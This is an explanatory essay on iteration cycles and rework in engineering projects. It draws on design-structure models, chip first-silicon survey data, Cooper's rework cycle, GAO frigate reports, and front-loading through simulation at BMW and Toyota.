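Another group of parameters concerned heat, including the rotor's width and how well it cooled. According to the model, engineers would work out each of these about 3.4 times, less than half as often as the deceleration rate. But the company had few simulations of heat in the brakes, so engineers had to run slow laboratory or road tests. Counting cycles without timing them would therefore have drawn attention to the wrong problem. After the study, the brake group started a substantial research effort to build better thermal models.

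The 7.2 was calculated rather than counted from company records, and the model contained no data on how long each task took. Smith and Eppinger found that changing the fractions slightly didn't affect which parameters belonged together. The totals are more sensitive. In the pump example, raising both fractions by a fifth, to 0.6 and 0.48, increases the repeated work on the housing by more than 40 per cent. The model is therefore more useful for identifying the worst loop than for predicting how many times engineers will repeat it.

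### Whether more cycles slow a project

More cycles don't necessarily delay the launch, because cycles vary in length. A company that builds cheap prototypes every two weeks may finish six cycles before a rival finishes two ten-week ones.

Eisenhardt and Tabrizi tested something close to this idea in the computer industry in 1995. According to AcaWiki's *Accelerating adaptive processes*, a summary of their study, they collected data on 72 projects, one major and one minor at each of 36 companies. They compared two strategies. In *compression*, a team treats development as a predictable series of steps and tries to shorten each one. In the *experiential* strategy, the team assumes that nobody can predict the steps, so it builds and tests often and uses the results to decide what to do next.

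Projects with more design iterations and more testing tended to be faster, as did those with frequent milestones, a powerful leader and a team drawn from several departments. Compression, which included computer-aided design, early involvement of suppliers and overlapping steps, was associated with faster projects only in mature parts of the industry. Rewarding people for keeping to the schedule didn't help.

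A slow project has more time to fit in extra iterations, which should make iterations look as if they slow projects down. Eisenhardt and Tabrizi found that projects with more iterations were faster, so this bias can't explain their result. But teams may have iterated more where prototypes were quick to make, and those projects might have been fast anyway. The result also comes from computer projects in the 1990s, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for a ship, where a second prototype would cost about as much as the product.

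Thomke (1998), in *Managing Experimentation in the Design of New Products*, compared the design of programmable and custom chips for similar jobs. An engineer can load a new design into a programmable chip at a desk and try it immediately, but a custom chip has to be made in a factory, so every physical trial is slow and expensive. Thomke found that designers of programmable chips went through many prototypes, while designers of custom chips had reason to get as much as possible right beforehand.

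The custom projects needed 2.2 times as many person-months as the programmable ones. Thomke attributed over 43 per cent of the difference to how the designers experimented. If a programmable project took 10 person-months, a comparable custom one would take 22, and more than 5 of the extra 12 would come from how the designers experimented. Person-months measure effort, so the programmable projects may not have finished 2.2 times sooner.

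*GET IT WRONG THE FIRST TIME, SAYS HARVARD PROFESSOR* (1998), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher, reports that the data came from a field study at a Massachusetts company and a questionnaire answered by hundreds of designers. It also describes Thomke's rule that designers should switch from simulation to prototypes when prototypes would find errors more efficiently. Simulation finds the early errors quickly, but each further error takes longer to find.

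Suppose making and testing a prototype takes 40 hours and reveals five errors, or one every eight hours. Designers should then keep simulating as long as finding each new error by simulation takes less than eight hours. If a programmable chip cuts the 40 hours to 5, they should switch to prototyping when simulation takes more than an hour per error, so they will build more prototypes. Some designers in Thomke's study switched too early because their allotted simulation time had run out.

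A similar calculation gives the best number of tests. Suppose that an undetected error causes more redesign the longer it goes unnoticed. With one test at the end of a phase, the redesign takes D weeks, and with n evenly spaced tests it takes D/n. If each test takes c weeks, the total delay is

cn + D/n

which is smallest when n = √(D/c). With 16 weeks of redesign and one-week tests, the best number is four, and the total delay is 8 weeks. One test would cause a delay of 17 weeks, and so would sixteen. If the company could shorten each test to a quarter of a week, the best number would rise to eight and the delay would fall to 4 weeks. Thomke and Bell derived a square-root rule of this kind in *Sequential Testing in Product Development* (2001), using costs instead of weeks.

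The rule explains how a faster project can have more cycles. Shorter tests make it worthwhile to test more often, and the extra tests catch errors before they cause much redesign. However, the rule assumes that each test is equally good at finding errors, and repeating the same test on the same part may find nothing new.

### Chips that work first time

Chip companies count physical cycles in *spins*, an unusually clear unit. A spin is one manufactured version of a chip, and *first-silicon success* means that the first spin was good enough for production. Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) gives a first-silicon success rate of 14 per cent for custom chips, the lowest in two decades. In the same survey, 75 per cent of the projects were behind schedule (cited in Wang, *Between Spark and Silicon*, 2026).

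Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that the rate of first-silicon success has fallen again, from 14.4 per cent in 2024 to 5 per cent. The overwhelming majority of respondents needed several spins. A companion summary, Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), adds that most projects were late and that *verification*, checking that a design does what it should, took about half of project time.

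Siemens EDA sells verification software, so it benefits if companies believe verification is a serious problem. A separate firm, Wilson Research Group, carried out the 2024 survey, but Siemens EDA wrote the questions and analysed the answers. Flaherty reports in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* that the company has developed AI tools to tackle the problem.

Flaherty also gives earlier rates of 32 per cent in 2020 and 24 per cent in 2022. Some of the fall between 2022 and 2024 may come from a change in how the survey found its respondents. According to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), the survey recruited from industry lists until 2022 and through a sample provider from 2024, although the 2024 report still describes a sample drawn from industry lists.

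The 2024 and 2026 surveys are easier to compare because they used the same recruitment method, but many respondents skipped certain questions in 2024. The 2026 sample included 320 people working on custom chips, so 5 per cent is only about 16 people. Many participants were working on processors and AI accelerators, which are probably harder than average to get right first time. The fall looks too large to be just chance, but 5 per cent is not a precise figure for the whole industry.

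A first-time success rate also doesn't give the average number of spins, because engineers learn from each failure and later spins are much more likely to succeed. A 5 per cent success rate would mean an average of 20 spins only if every spin had the same chance. Some companies may also plan the first spin as a prototype they never intend to sell. To estimate the time spent in cycles, an analyst needs the number of spins in each project and the length of each spin.

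Lateness does not closely track the need for extra spins. Historically, about 30 per cent of projects achieved first-silicon success and about two-thirds ran behind schedule, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. By 2024 the success rate had halved, but the share of late projects had risen only to three-quarters. Companies may already allow time for a second spin, or most projects may be late for other reasons.

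The number of spins that better reasoning could prevent depends on why the chips fail. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* lists the leading causes from the 2022 survey in order: logic or functional errors, analogue circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield. Engineers can in principle find every logic error before manufacture, because all the evidence is in the design. Low yield, where too many of the manufactured chips don't work, depends partly on the factory process.

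Logic errors were still a major cause in 2026, alongside problems with firmware, safety and security. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) suggests that more failures now arise when hardware and software run together under real conditions, even though each part passed its own checks. If so, engineers would need better models of the whole system to avoid a spin. But the survey didn't test this explanation, and Siemens EDA says the data doesn't establish any single cause.

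### Fewer cycles, shorter cycles or more from each

Smith and Eppinger say a loop can be sped up through faster iterations or fewer of them. Which saves more time depends on how much of each cycle is spent thinking. The next table compares three invented programmes, each with four cycles and three weeks of design and analysis per cycle.

| Building and running, per cycle | Total now | Design and analysis twice as fast | One cycle fewer |
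|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 16 weeks | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 7 weeks | 40 weeks | 34 weeks | 30 weeks |
| 17 weeks | 80 weeks | 74 weeks | 60 weeks |

Thinking twice as fast saves 6 weeks in every programme compared here, while avoiding one cycle saves between 4 weeks in the quickest programme and 20 in the slowest. With four cycles, faster thinking saves more time than avoiding a cycle only if thinking takes up more than half of each cycle. Faster thinking would therefore help engineers who work mostly in simulation, but those who wait for a factory would save more time by getting the design right in fewer cycles.

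Better judgement can remove cycles by making the initial guesses more accurate. If the pump's designers agreed early on the gap between impeller and housing, a change to one part would require less rework on the other. Halving both fractions in the two-part example, to 0.25 and 0.2, cuts the repeated work on the housing from 0.875 to 0.32. Smith and Eppinger suggest similar measures, such as specifying interfaces properly and having the people with the most closely linked tasks work in the same place.

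A team can also learn more from each cycle. The pump's engineers could have measured the strain in every wall during the first endurance test, instead of only checking whether anything broke. They could then have corrected any other weak walls in the same change to the mould. Simulation usually gives engineers more data per run than a physical test, although INFORMS notes that the data is often less accurate.

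AI tools that produce designs quickly do not necessarily shorten the cycle. Wang describes an assistant that rewrites part of a chip design within minutes. The new version passes the original tests, but the assistant may have changed how the chip resets or moved a delay somewhere else. Engineers still have to check the new version before accepting it. Extra versions can also lengthen the queue for simulation and review, as extra changes did in the climate-control model.

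Wang therefore proposes measuring the time until a change is accepted, rather than the time until an AI system has written it. Much of that time depends on how many earlier checks the change invalidates. A small edit can affect timing across a whole chip, while a large rewrite may leave checks on the rest of the design valid. Chip-software vendors have reported speed-ups of up to 50 times for selected tasks, but Wang points out that these figures do not measure how much sooner a chip is delivered.

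The pump has the same problem. An AI system might redraw the thin wall in a minute, but the company has to repeat the whole endurance test unless it can show that the results for the seals and motor still hold.

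## Measuring rework

The pump's housing drawing counted as finished at the end of week 6, but nobody noticed that its wall was too thin until about 18 weeks later. *Undiscovered rework* is faulty work that counts as finished because nobody has found the fault. Cooper considers it the biggest single cause of cost and schedule crises in projects.

### How the rework cycle works

Cooper's *rework cycle* treats a project as pieces of work, such as drawings, that move between pools. Every piece starts in the pool of *work to do*. People take pieces out at a rate that depends on how many people there are and how productive they are. The pieces they get right move to *work really done* and stay there.

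The other pieces look just as finished, but they contain mistakes, so they go into the pool of undiscovered rework. Somebody eventually finds each mistake, usually during a test or a later task that relies on the faulty piece. The piece then becomes *known rework* and waits for someone to redo it. The new version can also contain mistakes, in which case it returns to the pool of undiscovered rework.

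The *fraction correct* is the share of pieces of work that people get right on each pass. Cooper calls it "quality", but it doesn't measure how good the product is. The *discovery delay* is the average time between finishing a faulty piece of work and finding the fault.

A critical-path plan has no such loop. The planner can add a later task called "corrections", but has to guess what will need correcting and how long it will take. In *Project Dynamics*, a lecture at MIT, Lyneis (2012) points out that the simplest version of the rework cycle ignores the order of tasks. An analyst therefore needs the rework cycle to estimate how much work there will be, and the critical path to see how much of it delays the finish.

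If people get a fraction q of the work right on each pass, they have to do 1 − q of it a second time, (1 − q)² a third time, and so on. The average number of passes is

1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … = 1/q

With q = 0.6, the project takes 1.67 times the planned work, and 40 per cent of the total is rework. In general, the share of rework is 1 − q, so rework is most of the work only when q is below 0.5.

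This assumes that correcting a piece takes as much effort as producing it. If a correction takes half as much, a q of 0.6 means 1.33 times the planned work.

### Reported and real progress

The formula gives the amount of work but not how long it takes, which also depends on the discovery delay. Suppose a team has to produce 1,000 drawings and can complete 200 a month, so its manager plans for five months. Only 60 per cent of the drawings are right on each pass, and faults are discovered two months late, so a mistake made in January is discovered at the end of March.

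| Month | Drawings completed, including corrections | Faults found | Reported as done | Really done | Undiscovered rework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 2 | 200 | 0 | 400 | 240 | 160 |
| 3 | 200 | 80 | 520 | 360 | 160 |
| 4 | 200 | 80 | 640 | 480 | 160 |
| 5 | 200 | 80 | 760 | 600 | 160 |
| 6 | 200 | 80 | 880 | 720 | 160 |
| 7 | 120 | 80 | 920 | 792 | 128 |
| 8 | 80 | 80 | 920 | 840 | 80 |
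| 9 | 80 | 48 | 952 | 888 | 64 |

After two months the team appears to be exactly on schedule, with 40 per cent of the drawings done, but the real figure is 24 per cent. In month 8 it completes 80 drawings and finds faults in 80 old ones, so reported progress doesn't change.

The team actually finishes 95 per cent of the drawings in month 12. It does only about eight months' worth of work in total, but from month 7 it runs short of things to do because many of the remaining faults are still undiscovered.

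Cooper describes a client with the same problem on a much larger scale. About 1,000 people were developing a new system, and reported progress was about 70 per cent at both the start and the end of what the client called the "Lost Year". According to Cooper's model, real progress rose from about 30 per cent to 60 during that year, while the team corrected work that it had already counted as done.

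Official records of an American warship programme show a similar gap. GAO's *Navy Frigate* (2024) found that the Navy scored a design document as 50 to 75 per cent complete as soon as the shipbuilder submitted it, whatever its quality. Some documents contained no design content. By February 2024, a year and a half after construction began, the Navy had approved only 168 of the 511 documents, about a third. If the shipbuilder had submitted all the others and every document counted equally, the Navy would have scored the design as 66 to 83 per cent complete.

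By September 2023 the shipbuilder had completed 3.6 per cent of the first ship, instead of the planned 35.5 per cent. The Navy later changed its scoring, and GAO reports that a document now earns either full credit or none. gCaptain's *Navy and Coast Guard Keep Building Ships Before the Blueprints Are Finished* reports that the first two frigates will be finished after a 36-month delay and that the Navy has cancelled four others.

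Navy engineers knew that some documents were nearly empty, so not all of the frigate's gap was undiscovered rework. But the gap shows that a large programme can measure its progress by what people have handed in, and start building on that basis.

### From a shipyard's claim to sixty programmes

The rework cycle began as evidence in a dispute over money between Litton and the US Navy. Litton's Ingalls shipyard was building two classes of ship for the Navy under contracts from 1969 and 1970. By June 1978, Litton expected to lose $647 million on the contracts if it recovered nothing from its claims against the Navy, according to *Two Navy Ship Contracts Modified by Public Law 85-804*, a GAO review.

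Litton argued that the Navy's delays and design changes had disrupted its work, and claimed $500 million. Its consultants built a computer simulation of both programmes to estimate what the ships would have cost without those delays and changes. Cooper's *Naval Ship Production* (1980) reports that the Navy settled out of court for $447 million, and that the simulation was the basis for at least $200–300 million of this. The System Dynamics Society's *Litton Wins $500M Settlement in Shipbuilding Project Dispute* gives the settlement as $500 million, but that was the amount Litton claimed.

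The settlement is weak evidence that the model was right, because the Navy may have had other reasons to settle. GAO's review attributes the delays and extra costs to both the Navy and Litton. But Litton later used the model to manage its shipyard, which suggests its managers found it useful outside the dispute.

By 1993 Cooper had analysed sixty-odd programmes in shipbuilding, aerospace, defence electronics, telecommunications, software and large construction. The next table gives the range for four types of programme. Cooper counts full rounds of rework, and the last column uses the 1/q formula to convert these counts into a fraction correct.

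| Type of project | Full rounds of rework | Fraction correct |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | Few to 1.5 | 0.9 to 0.4 |
| Design of large construction projects | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.67 to 0.29 |
| Electronic systems, hardware and software | 1 to 9 | 0.5 to 0.1 |
| Advanced military aerospace | 4 or more | 0.2 or less |

When the fraction correct is 0.2, four-fifths of the work is rework. Cooper found lower fractions where a project attempted a bigger technological leap, so part of this rework may come from learning how to build something new. The fraction also varies widely within each project type, and one electronics project might need five times as much engineering work as another of the same planned size.

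Discovery delays were typically a quarter to three-quarters of the time scheduled for the original design work, so a mistake in a two-year design phase would stay hidden for 6 to 18 months. In Cooper's simulations, shortening this delay saved the most time when the fraction correct was neither very high nor very low. There are few mistakes to find when the fraction is very high, and people soon make new mistakes in the corrections when it is very low.

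*The dynamics of project performance* (Reichelt and Lyneis, 1999) uses a sample of large, complex development projects to explain why overruns persist despite decades of effort to improve project management. It attributes them largely to planning methods that leave out rework, the vicious circles that lower productivity and accuracy as a project goes on, and the effect of one phase's mistakes on the next.

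Lyneis and Ford (2007) call the last of these "errors build errors" in *System dynamics applied to project management*. An engineer who works carefully from a wrong drawing will still design a wrong bracket. They describe project management as one of the most successful uses of *system dynamics*, the simulation method behind the rework cycle. But their measures of success include consulting revenues, which show that clients valued the models, not that the estimates of rework were accurate.

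### How well the evidence holds up

Cooper acknowledges that managers rarely call in consultants when a project is running smoothly. So the true ranges for the fraction correct probably extend higher than the table shows, and an average of Cooper's projects would overstate the rework in an ordinary project.

A second problem is that modellers often choose a model's numbers to fit the project's history. Lyneis tells students to first estimate each effect from common sense, then check it by comparing the simulation with real data. But different numbers can fit the same data. If we know only that a project used twice its planned hours, we can't tell whether its engineers got half of their work right or got everything right but worked at half the expected speed.

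Lyneis argues that leaving an effect out of a model because its size must be guessed amounts to setting it to zero, the one value that is certainly wrong. That is a good reason to include rework, but not to trust any particular figure for it.

In *Inter-phase Feedbacks in Construction Projects*, Parvan, Rahmandad and Haghani tested a rework-cycle model on projects that were not chosen for being in trouble. They used records of 30 building projects at a public American university, with budgets between $0.5 million and $60 million. They fitted the model to 15 of the projects, then used it to forecast the cost and duration of the other 15 from their original plans.

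According to the fitted model, people got an average of 21 per cent of the design work and 7 per cent of the construction work wrong on each pass. The fraction correct for design was therefore 0.79, well above Cooper's range of 0.29 to 0.67 for large construction projects. Cooper's examples were power plants and warships that cost more than $1 billion each, so a university building should be easier to get right.

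Design mistakes in these projects stayed hidden for a long time and slowed construction. If 10 per cent of the design had undiscovered mistakes, construction went about 11 per cent more slowly. Construction also exposed the mistakes, and by the end people were finding them more than twice as fast as they would have otherwise.

Together, these effects between design and construction made the average project about 6 per cent longer and 1 per cent more expensive. They accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in cost, but only 4 per cent of the variation in duration. These figures don't include the time people spent correcting mistakes within each phase.

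The forecasts did well on the other 15 projects, whose results were spread across the predicted ranges about as they should have been, although the ranges were wide. But Parvan and colleagues had to fit 93 numbers to the first 15 projects, and they inferred the error rates from dates and payments instead of counting errors, so extra work that the university requested could look like rework. They also warn against using the fitted numbers for very different projects, and expect the effects to be stronger in more complex ones.

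Studies that measure the cost of rework directly give much smaller figures than Cooper's. *Measuring the Impact of Rework on Construction Cost Performance*, using data from 359 projects, reports that the direct cost of rework is often 5 per cent of construction cost. *Capturing rework costs in projects* (Love and Sohal, 2003) puts it at 3.15 and 2.4 per cent of the contract value in two projects. *Modeling the Impact of Design Rework on Transportation Infrastructure Construction Project Performance* (2014) cites research in which rework raised construction costs by up to 12.4 per cent of the contract price.

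These results don't contradict Cooper, because Cooper counted design and engineering work and left out building units to a settled design. Most of a construction budget pays for materials and for labour on familiar tasks. The results show that Cooper's fractions apply to engineering effort and not to a programme's total cost.

Rework that takes little labour can still take up a lot of the schedule. For the pump, rework accounted for 9 per cent of the labour but 24 per cent of the lead time.

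Many companies may not have good enough records to measure their own fraction correct. *Estimating project performance through a system dynamics learning model* (Walworth, Yearworth and colleagues, 2016) describes work at Thales UK, which develops complex engineering systems. The researchers expected to predict a project's normal progress from data on earlier projects, but the data was too noisy. They built a rework-cycle model instead, and had to judge it mostly by asking experienced managers and by comparing the shape of its curves with published ones.

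### Estimating rework from a company's records

Cooper's method starts with the drawing register. The analyst counts the revisions in one round, divides by the number of drawings in the round before, and subtracts the result from 1. If engineers issued 500 A revisions and later had to replace 350 of them with B revisions, the fraction correct for the A revisions was

1 − 350/500 = 0.30

Cooper adjusts such figures for effort, because later revisions usually take less work. If a B revision takes a quarter as many hours as an A revision, the 350 revisions equal 87.5 full ones, and the fraction correct rises from 0.30 to about 0.83. An analyst who skips this step could greatly overestimate the rework.

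The estimate is also too optimistic while the project is still running. If engineers have issued only 100 of the eventual 350 B revisions, the same calculation gives 0.80. The estimate is reliable only for drawings old enough that most of their faults have been found.

To estimate the discovery delay, the analyst plots the running total of each round of revisions against time and measures the horizontal gap between the curves for successive rounds. If the 300th A revision came out in March and the 300th B revision in September, the gap is six months. This includes the time engineers spent waiting for the change to be approved and redrawing the part, so the true discovery delay is shorter.

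An engineering change order should show when somebody reported the problem, so an analyst can measure the discovery delay, which runs from the release of the faulty drawing to that report. Change orders may also give the reason for the change, which lets the analyst separate mistakes from new customer requests and planned improvements. All three may take up engineers' time, but more careful work would prevent only the mistakes.

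Test records show which designs failed and how long the repeat tests took. However, a repeat test is not always design rework. For example, the technician may have had to repeat it because a sensor broke.

One fault can appear in all three sets of records. The pump's thin wall would show up as a revised drawing, a change order for the mould and a second endurance test. An analyst who added up the records would count three faults instead of one. A better method is to link the records for each fault, add up the hours once, and then check how many weeks the fault added to the critical path.

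After a project has finished, the analyst can also calculate its real progress at any date by dividing the hours spent up to then by the project's total hours. If a manager reported 80 per cent after 6,000 hours and the project took 12,000, it was really half finished. Cooper suggests plotting reported against real progress so that the company can correct the reports on its next project.

### When working faster takes longer

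Managers who discover that a project is late often make people hurry. Cooper (1994) argues in *The $2,000 hour* that overtime, pressure to produce more and rapid hiring can delay the project further. Tired people produce less per hour and make more mistakes, and experienced staff spend time training new hires.

Lyneis models this by making some of the extra output faulty. Suppose pressure raises a team's output from 40 drawings a week to 48. At a sensitivity of 0.5, half of the extra eight drawings contain errors. The team gains four good drawings but also releases four bad ones that other people will base their work on.

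Such knock-on mistakes can make a project exceed its planned effort even when the plan allows for rework. In one of Lyneis's examples, 40 people have 30 months to complete 1,000 tasks, and each person completes one task a month. The plan provides 1,200 person-months, including 200 for rework. With a fraction correct of 0.85, the 1/q formula gives 1,176 person-months, so the plan looks just large enough. In the simulation, the project takes 1,570 person-months, partly because undiscovered mistakes cause new ones and lower the fraction correct.

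Corrections can also create work that was never in the plan. Taylor, Ford and Johnson, in *Why Good Projects Go Bad*, give the example of a concrete column with the wrong reinforcement. If builders discover the error after they have built the floor above, they have to put up temporary supports before they can replace the column. If each faulty piece creates r extra pieces of this kind, and people get these wrong as often as the rest, the total work becomes

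1/[1 − (1 − q)(1 + r)]

times the plan. With q = 0.6 and r = 0.5, it is 2.5 times the plan instead of 1.67. If r reaches 1.5, every piece that people complete creates another piece on average, and the project never ends.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the two reactors at the Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee crossed such a threshold. Both were due to be running by mid-1977, but at that point they were 57 and 49 per cent complete. In the following years their reported progress stalled or fell. Redesigning one containment vessel had required new anchor bolts and thicker steel plates. Rework was not the only cause of the delay, because safety concerns also stopped work for five years.

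The same trade-off between speed and accuracy applies when better tools, such as AI systems, make the work faster. The next table applies five sets of assumptions to the 1,000 drawings.

| Drawings per month | Fraction correct | When faults come to light | Total drawings, including corrections | Month in which 95% are really done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.6 | Two months late | 1,667 | 12 |
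| 400 | 0.6 | Two months late | 1,667 | 10 |
| 400 | 0.4 | Two months late | 2,500 | 18 |
| 200 | 0.8 | Two months late | 1,250 | 8 |
| 200 | 0.6 | End of the same month | 1,667 | 9 |

Doubling the team's speed saves only two months, because most of the time after the first round is spent waiting for faults to be found. Halving the share of mistakes saves four months, even at the same speed.

In the third row, the team works twice as fast but gets only 40 per cent of its drawings right. In a full month it produces 160 correct drawings instead of 120, and the whole job takes less labour. It still finishes six months later than the original team, because more drawings repeat the cycle and each round takes at least two months. The delay would be shorter if faster work also exposed faults sooner, as it might if other engineers found them while using the drawings, but a fault that appears only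 in a 1,000-hour test would stay hidden just as long.

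## Finding faults earlier

In the example of the 1,000 drawings, the project finished three months earlier when engineers found faults by the end of the month instead of two months late, although they made just as many mistakes. *Front-loading* means finding and solving design problems in earlier phases, before they become expensive to correct. *The effect of “front-loading” problem-solving on product development performance* (Thomke and Fujimoto, 2000) describes two ways to do it. A company can apply its knowledge of past problems to a new project, or use faster methods, such as simulation, to find and solve new problems sooner.

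### Learning from earlier projects

At the end of a project, engineers can write a *postmortem*, a report on what went wrong and how they fixed it. The report helps only if the next designer reads it in time. Toyota uses checklists that designers consult as they work, according to *Toyota's Principles of Set-Based Concurrent Engineering* in MIT Sloan Management Review. Its first author, Durward Sobek, spent six months in Japan interviewing Toyota's engineers and suppliers.

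The engineers responsible for each major part of a car keep a checklist of what they know will work. One item is that piston rings of standard material should be at least 1.8 mm thick. When a new car programme starts, production engineers give their latest checklist to the body engineers, who update their own and pass it to the stylists. If a design departs from a checklist, the groups discuss that point.

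Most of the American car companies that Sobek's team studied kept no such standards, though older engineers remembered using them before the 1980s. Manufacturing engineers usually waited for a drawing before they told the designers what the factory couldn't make. By then the designers had already done work they might have to change.

A reviewer might have caught the fault in the pump housing with a checklist that included the wall thicknesses of earlier housings, because the new wall was unusually thin. A computer simulation of the stresses might have missed the fault, because the designer had misread the pressure rating and would probably have entered the same wrong pressure in the model.

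Checklists are less useful for new technology, since nobody has made the relevant mistakes yet. For familiar products, an AI system that could read every old test report would make checklists easier to compile, as long as somebody had recorded why each part failed.

### Finding new problems with simulation

Thomke and Fujimoto's examples include the *digital mock-ups* used at Boeing and Chrysler. These are computer models of a whole product that show where two parts would occupy the same space. Without a mock-up, engineers may not find such a clash until they first assemble the product at full scale, when fixing it is very expensive.

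*Crash simulation* divides a digital car into many small pieces and calculates how each one deforms in a collision. In *The impact of crash simulation on productivity and problem-solving in automotive R&D*, Spethmann, Thomke and Herstatt traced 35 years of its use through 29 interviews with experts from the major German car makers and American universities. They identified five phases, each bringing a major change in either productivity or problem-solving.

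BMW's engineers used to wait months for feedback from physical prototypes, according to *Experimentation Matters*, Gupta's review of Thomke's book of the same name. Crash results arrived so late that the engineers had lost their enthusiasm for new ideas. In the late 1990s, BMW was selling fewer cars of each model and needed to develop models faster. It decided to crash virtual cars while other engineers were still designing the real one, to find problems and drop bad ideas before spending much on them.

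According to Thomke's MIT Sloan Management Review article on innovation tools, BMW had to change its software, reorganise how its departments worked together and abandon habits that had served it well. The case shows how simulation can reveal problems earlier, but it doesn't separate the effect of the simulation from that of the reorganisation.

Thomke and Fujimoto also did a field study at Toyota, where a systematic effort helped the company find and solve problems earlier in development. This alone doesn't prove that Toyota developed cars faster, because a company can find faults sooner and still build the same prototypes on the same dates.

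Fujimoto presents front-loading as a key method by which some Japanese companies cut engineering lead time by ten months in the mid-1990s. His evidence comes from case studies, so other changes at those companies may account for some of the reduction.

In the study of 72 car projects, some Japanese makers ran their first crash simulations only months after they began laying out the vehicle, while makers elsewhere started months later than that. The early models were probably far from perfect, but Thomke argues that creating and testing them forced engineers to talk to each other and solve problems. Companies that simulated earlier also gave their engineers physical prototypes much sooner.

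### A quick test before a slow one

Suppose a new machine has 20 design faults. A simulation takes two weeks and catches 70 per cent of them. Building and testing a prototype takes 12 weeks and catches 95 per cent of the faults still in the design. Correcting a fault takes half a day if the simulation finds it, a week if the prototype finds it and eight weeks if it appears after the factory has its production tools. The table is based on the assumption that engineers correct the faults one at a time on the critical path.

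| | Simulation alone | Prototype alone | Simulation, then prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found by simulation | 14 | – | 14 |
| Faults found by prototype | – | 19 | 5.7 |
| Faults found later | 6 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Weeks of building and testing | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Weeks of correcting | 49.4 | 27 | 9.5 |
| Total weeks | 51.4 | 39 | 23.5 |

The simulation is a poor replacement for the prototype here, because six faults remain undetected until they are expensive to correct. But running the simulation before building the prototype saves 15.5 weeks.

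The 0.3 may be too optimistic, because both tests can miss the same faults for the same reason. For example, neither will reveal a seal that fails only in salty water if nobody thinks of using the machine at sea. If the simulation always misses the one fault that the prototype misses, the total rises to about 28 weeks.

The best choice depends heavily on how long late corrections take. With the other numbers unchanged, the company should skip the prototype if correcting a late fault takes less than about three weeks. Corrections could be that quick for a product that the company can alter without new tools, but rarely for a car body, whose press dies take months to make.

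### When simulation replaces a prototype

The calculation assumes that engineers can correct the prototype they have. If any serious fault would force them to build another, the simulation avoids the need for a second prototype only when it catches every serious fault. If there are two such faults, a simulation that catches each one 70 per cent of the time catches both in 49 per cent of programmes. If there are ten, it catches them all in less than 3 per cent. To have an even chance of catching all ten, it would have to catch each one about 93 per cent of the time.

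A fairly good simulation can save many weeks of corrections in a complicated programme, even if it doesn't replace any prototypes. In the pump programme, a stress simulation with the right pressure could have saved the nine weeks of rework. The endurance test would still have taken six weeks, but the pump would have passed the first time.

If an authority requires a physical test, the company also needs permission to replace it. Germany's motor transport authority, the KBA, now accepts BMW's simulations as equivalent to certain physical crash tests, according to BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026). *Homologation* means proving that a new model meets the legal requirements. BMW had spent about twenty years checking its simulations against physical crashes, and began developing the approval method in 2024. The inspection company TÜV SÜD had to audit the method before the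 KBA would accept it.

BMW ran about 90,000 crash simulations for its latest 7 Series. A complex one can take around 30 hours on about 300 processors, so engineers who need each result to choose the next design can run only about five a week. BMW is working with Mistral AI to analyse virtual crash tests faster (BMW Group, 2026). That would shorten the analysis but not the 30 hours of computing, and so far it is an aim rather than a measured saving.

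The KBA's decision is good evidence that a regulator will accept simulation for a familiar type of test with a long record of physical results to compare it with. It is much weaker evidence for a new type of machine, which has no such record. BMW reports that it uses fewer prototypes and spends less time on set-up and test rigs, but it doesn't say how much sooner a car goes on sale. That depends on whether the crash tests were on the critical path.

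### The same tools without the gain

Western car makers fell further behind their Japanese competitors on lead time in the late 1990s, despite their more detailed crash models. They also built at least as many physical prototypes. Across the whole study, Thomke found no significant fall in the number of prototypes per project.

One reason was that engineers didn't trust the simulations. Some had spent decades learning from physical crashes, and when managers gave them a bigger budget for simulation, they built extra prototypes to check the results, so the company paid for both. The virtual tests were sometimes poor substitutes, but Thomke considers much of the extra crash testing wasteful.

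Without simulation, the companies might have needed even more prototypes to meet tighter safety rules, so the tools may have helped even though the number of prototypes didn't fall. That number also seems to have depended on money. Thomke found that a car's complexity didn't predict how many prototypes a project built, but projects for cars with higher expected sales had bigger prototype budgets and built more.

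Western companies also employed more specialists to run the software. A designer who wanted to try an idea had to hand it to a specialist and wait, in the same kind of queue that slowed the climate-control changes. Japanese engineers did more of the computer work themselves, often with simpler tools. An AI system that let designers run their own simulations could remove that wait, provided they could tell when the results were wrong.

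Front-loading can also fail because nobody has time for it. Black describes how companies that concentrate on fixing the products nearest to launch undermine testing in their other projects. Those projects then probably reach launch with more undiscovered faults and take engineers away from the projects that follow.

### Toyota's return to physical prototypes

Toyota later decided that it had gone too far in replacing prototypes with simulation. In an article for Machine Design, the company says it made the change to save money, and then began to see problems it had never had before. Its digital tests showed the engine of the 2001–2003 Prius working well for hundreds of thousands of miles. But after the cars had been on American roads for several years, certain fuels had left carbon deposits in the engines, and a warning light kept coming on. The simulation missed the problem because it didn't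 match American conditions.

In 2007 Toyota announced that it would build more prototypes and hire more engineers. Its recalls had reached a record in 2005, and its engineers and executives partly blamed virtual prototypes and faster development, according to Rechtin's *Toyota slows development process to preserve reputation* (2007). The brand had also slipped from fourth to seventh in a leading survey of new-car quality (WardsAuto, *Customer First*, 2007). Toyota's lead times were then at most about 26 months, and the company planned to add at least three to six months, according to Just Auto's *Toyota extends development times in pursuit of higher quality*.

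Simulation was probably not the only cause. Yukihiro Okane, chief engineer of the 2008 Highlander, told Rechtin that cars had become more complex and everyone had felt short of resources. He said engineers had too often used drawings for trial and error, and that even a tiny mistake could cause problems in prototyping or manufacturing. Tools that produce drawings faster could encourage more of this trial and error.

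The Highlander, the first car to use the new process, went from design freeze to production in 17 months, compared with 24 for the previous model, because Toyota assigned more engineers to it. Okane said the company had originally expected him to take even less time. Building more prototypes probably still lengthened the car's development.

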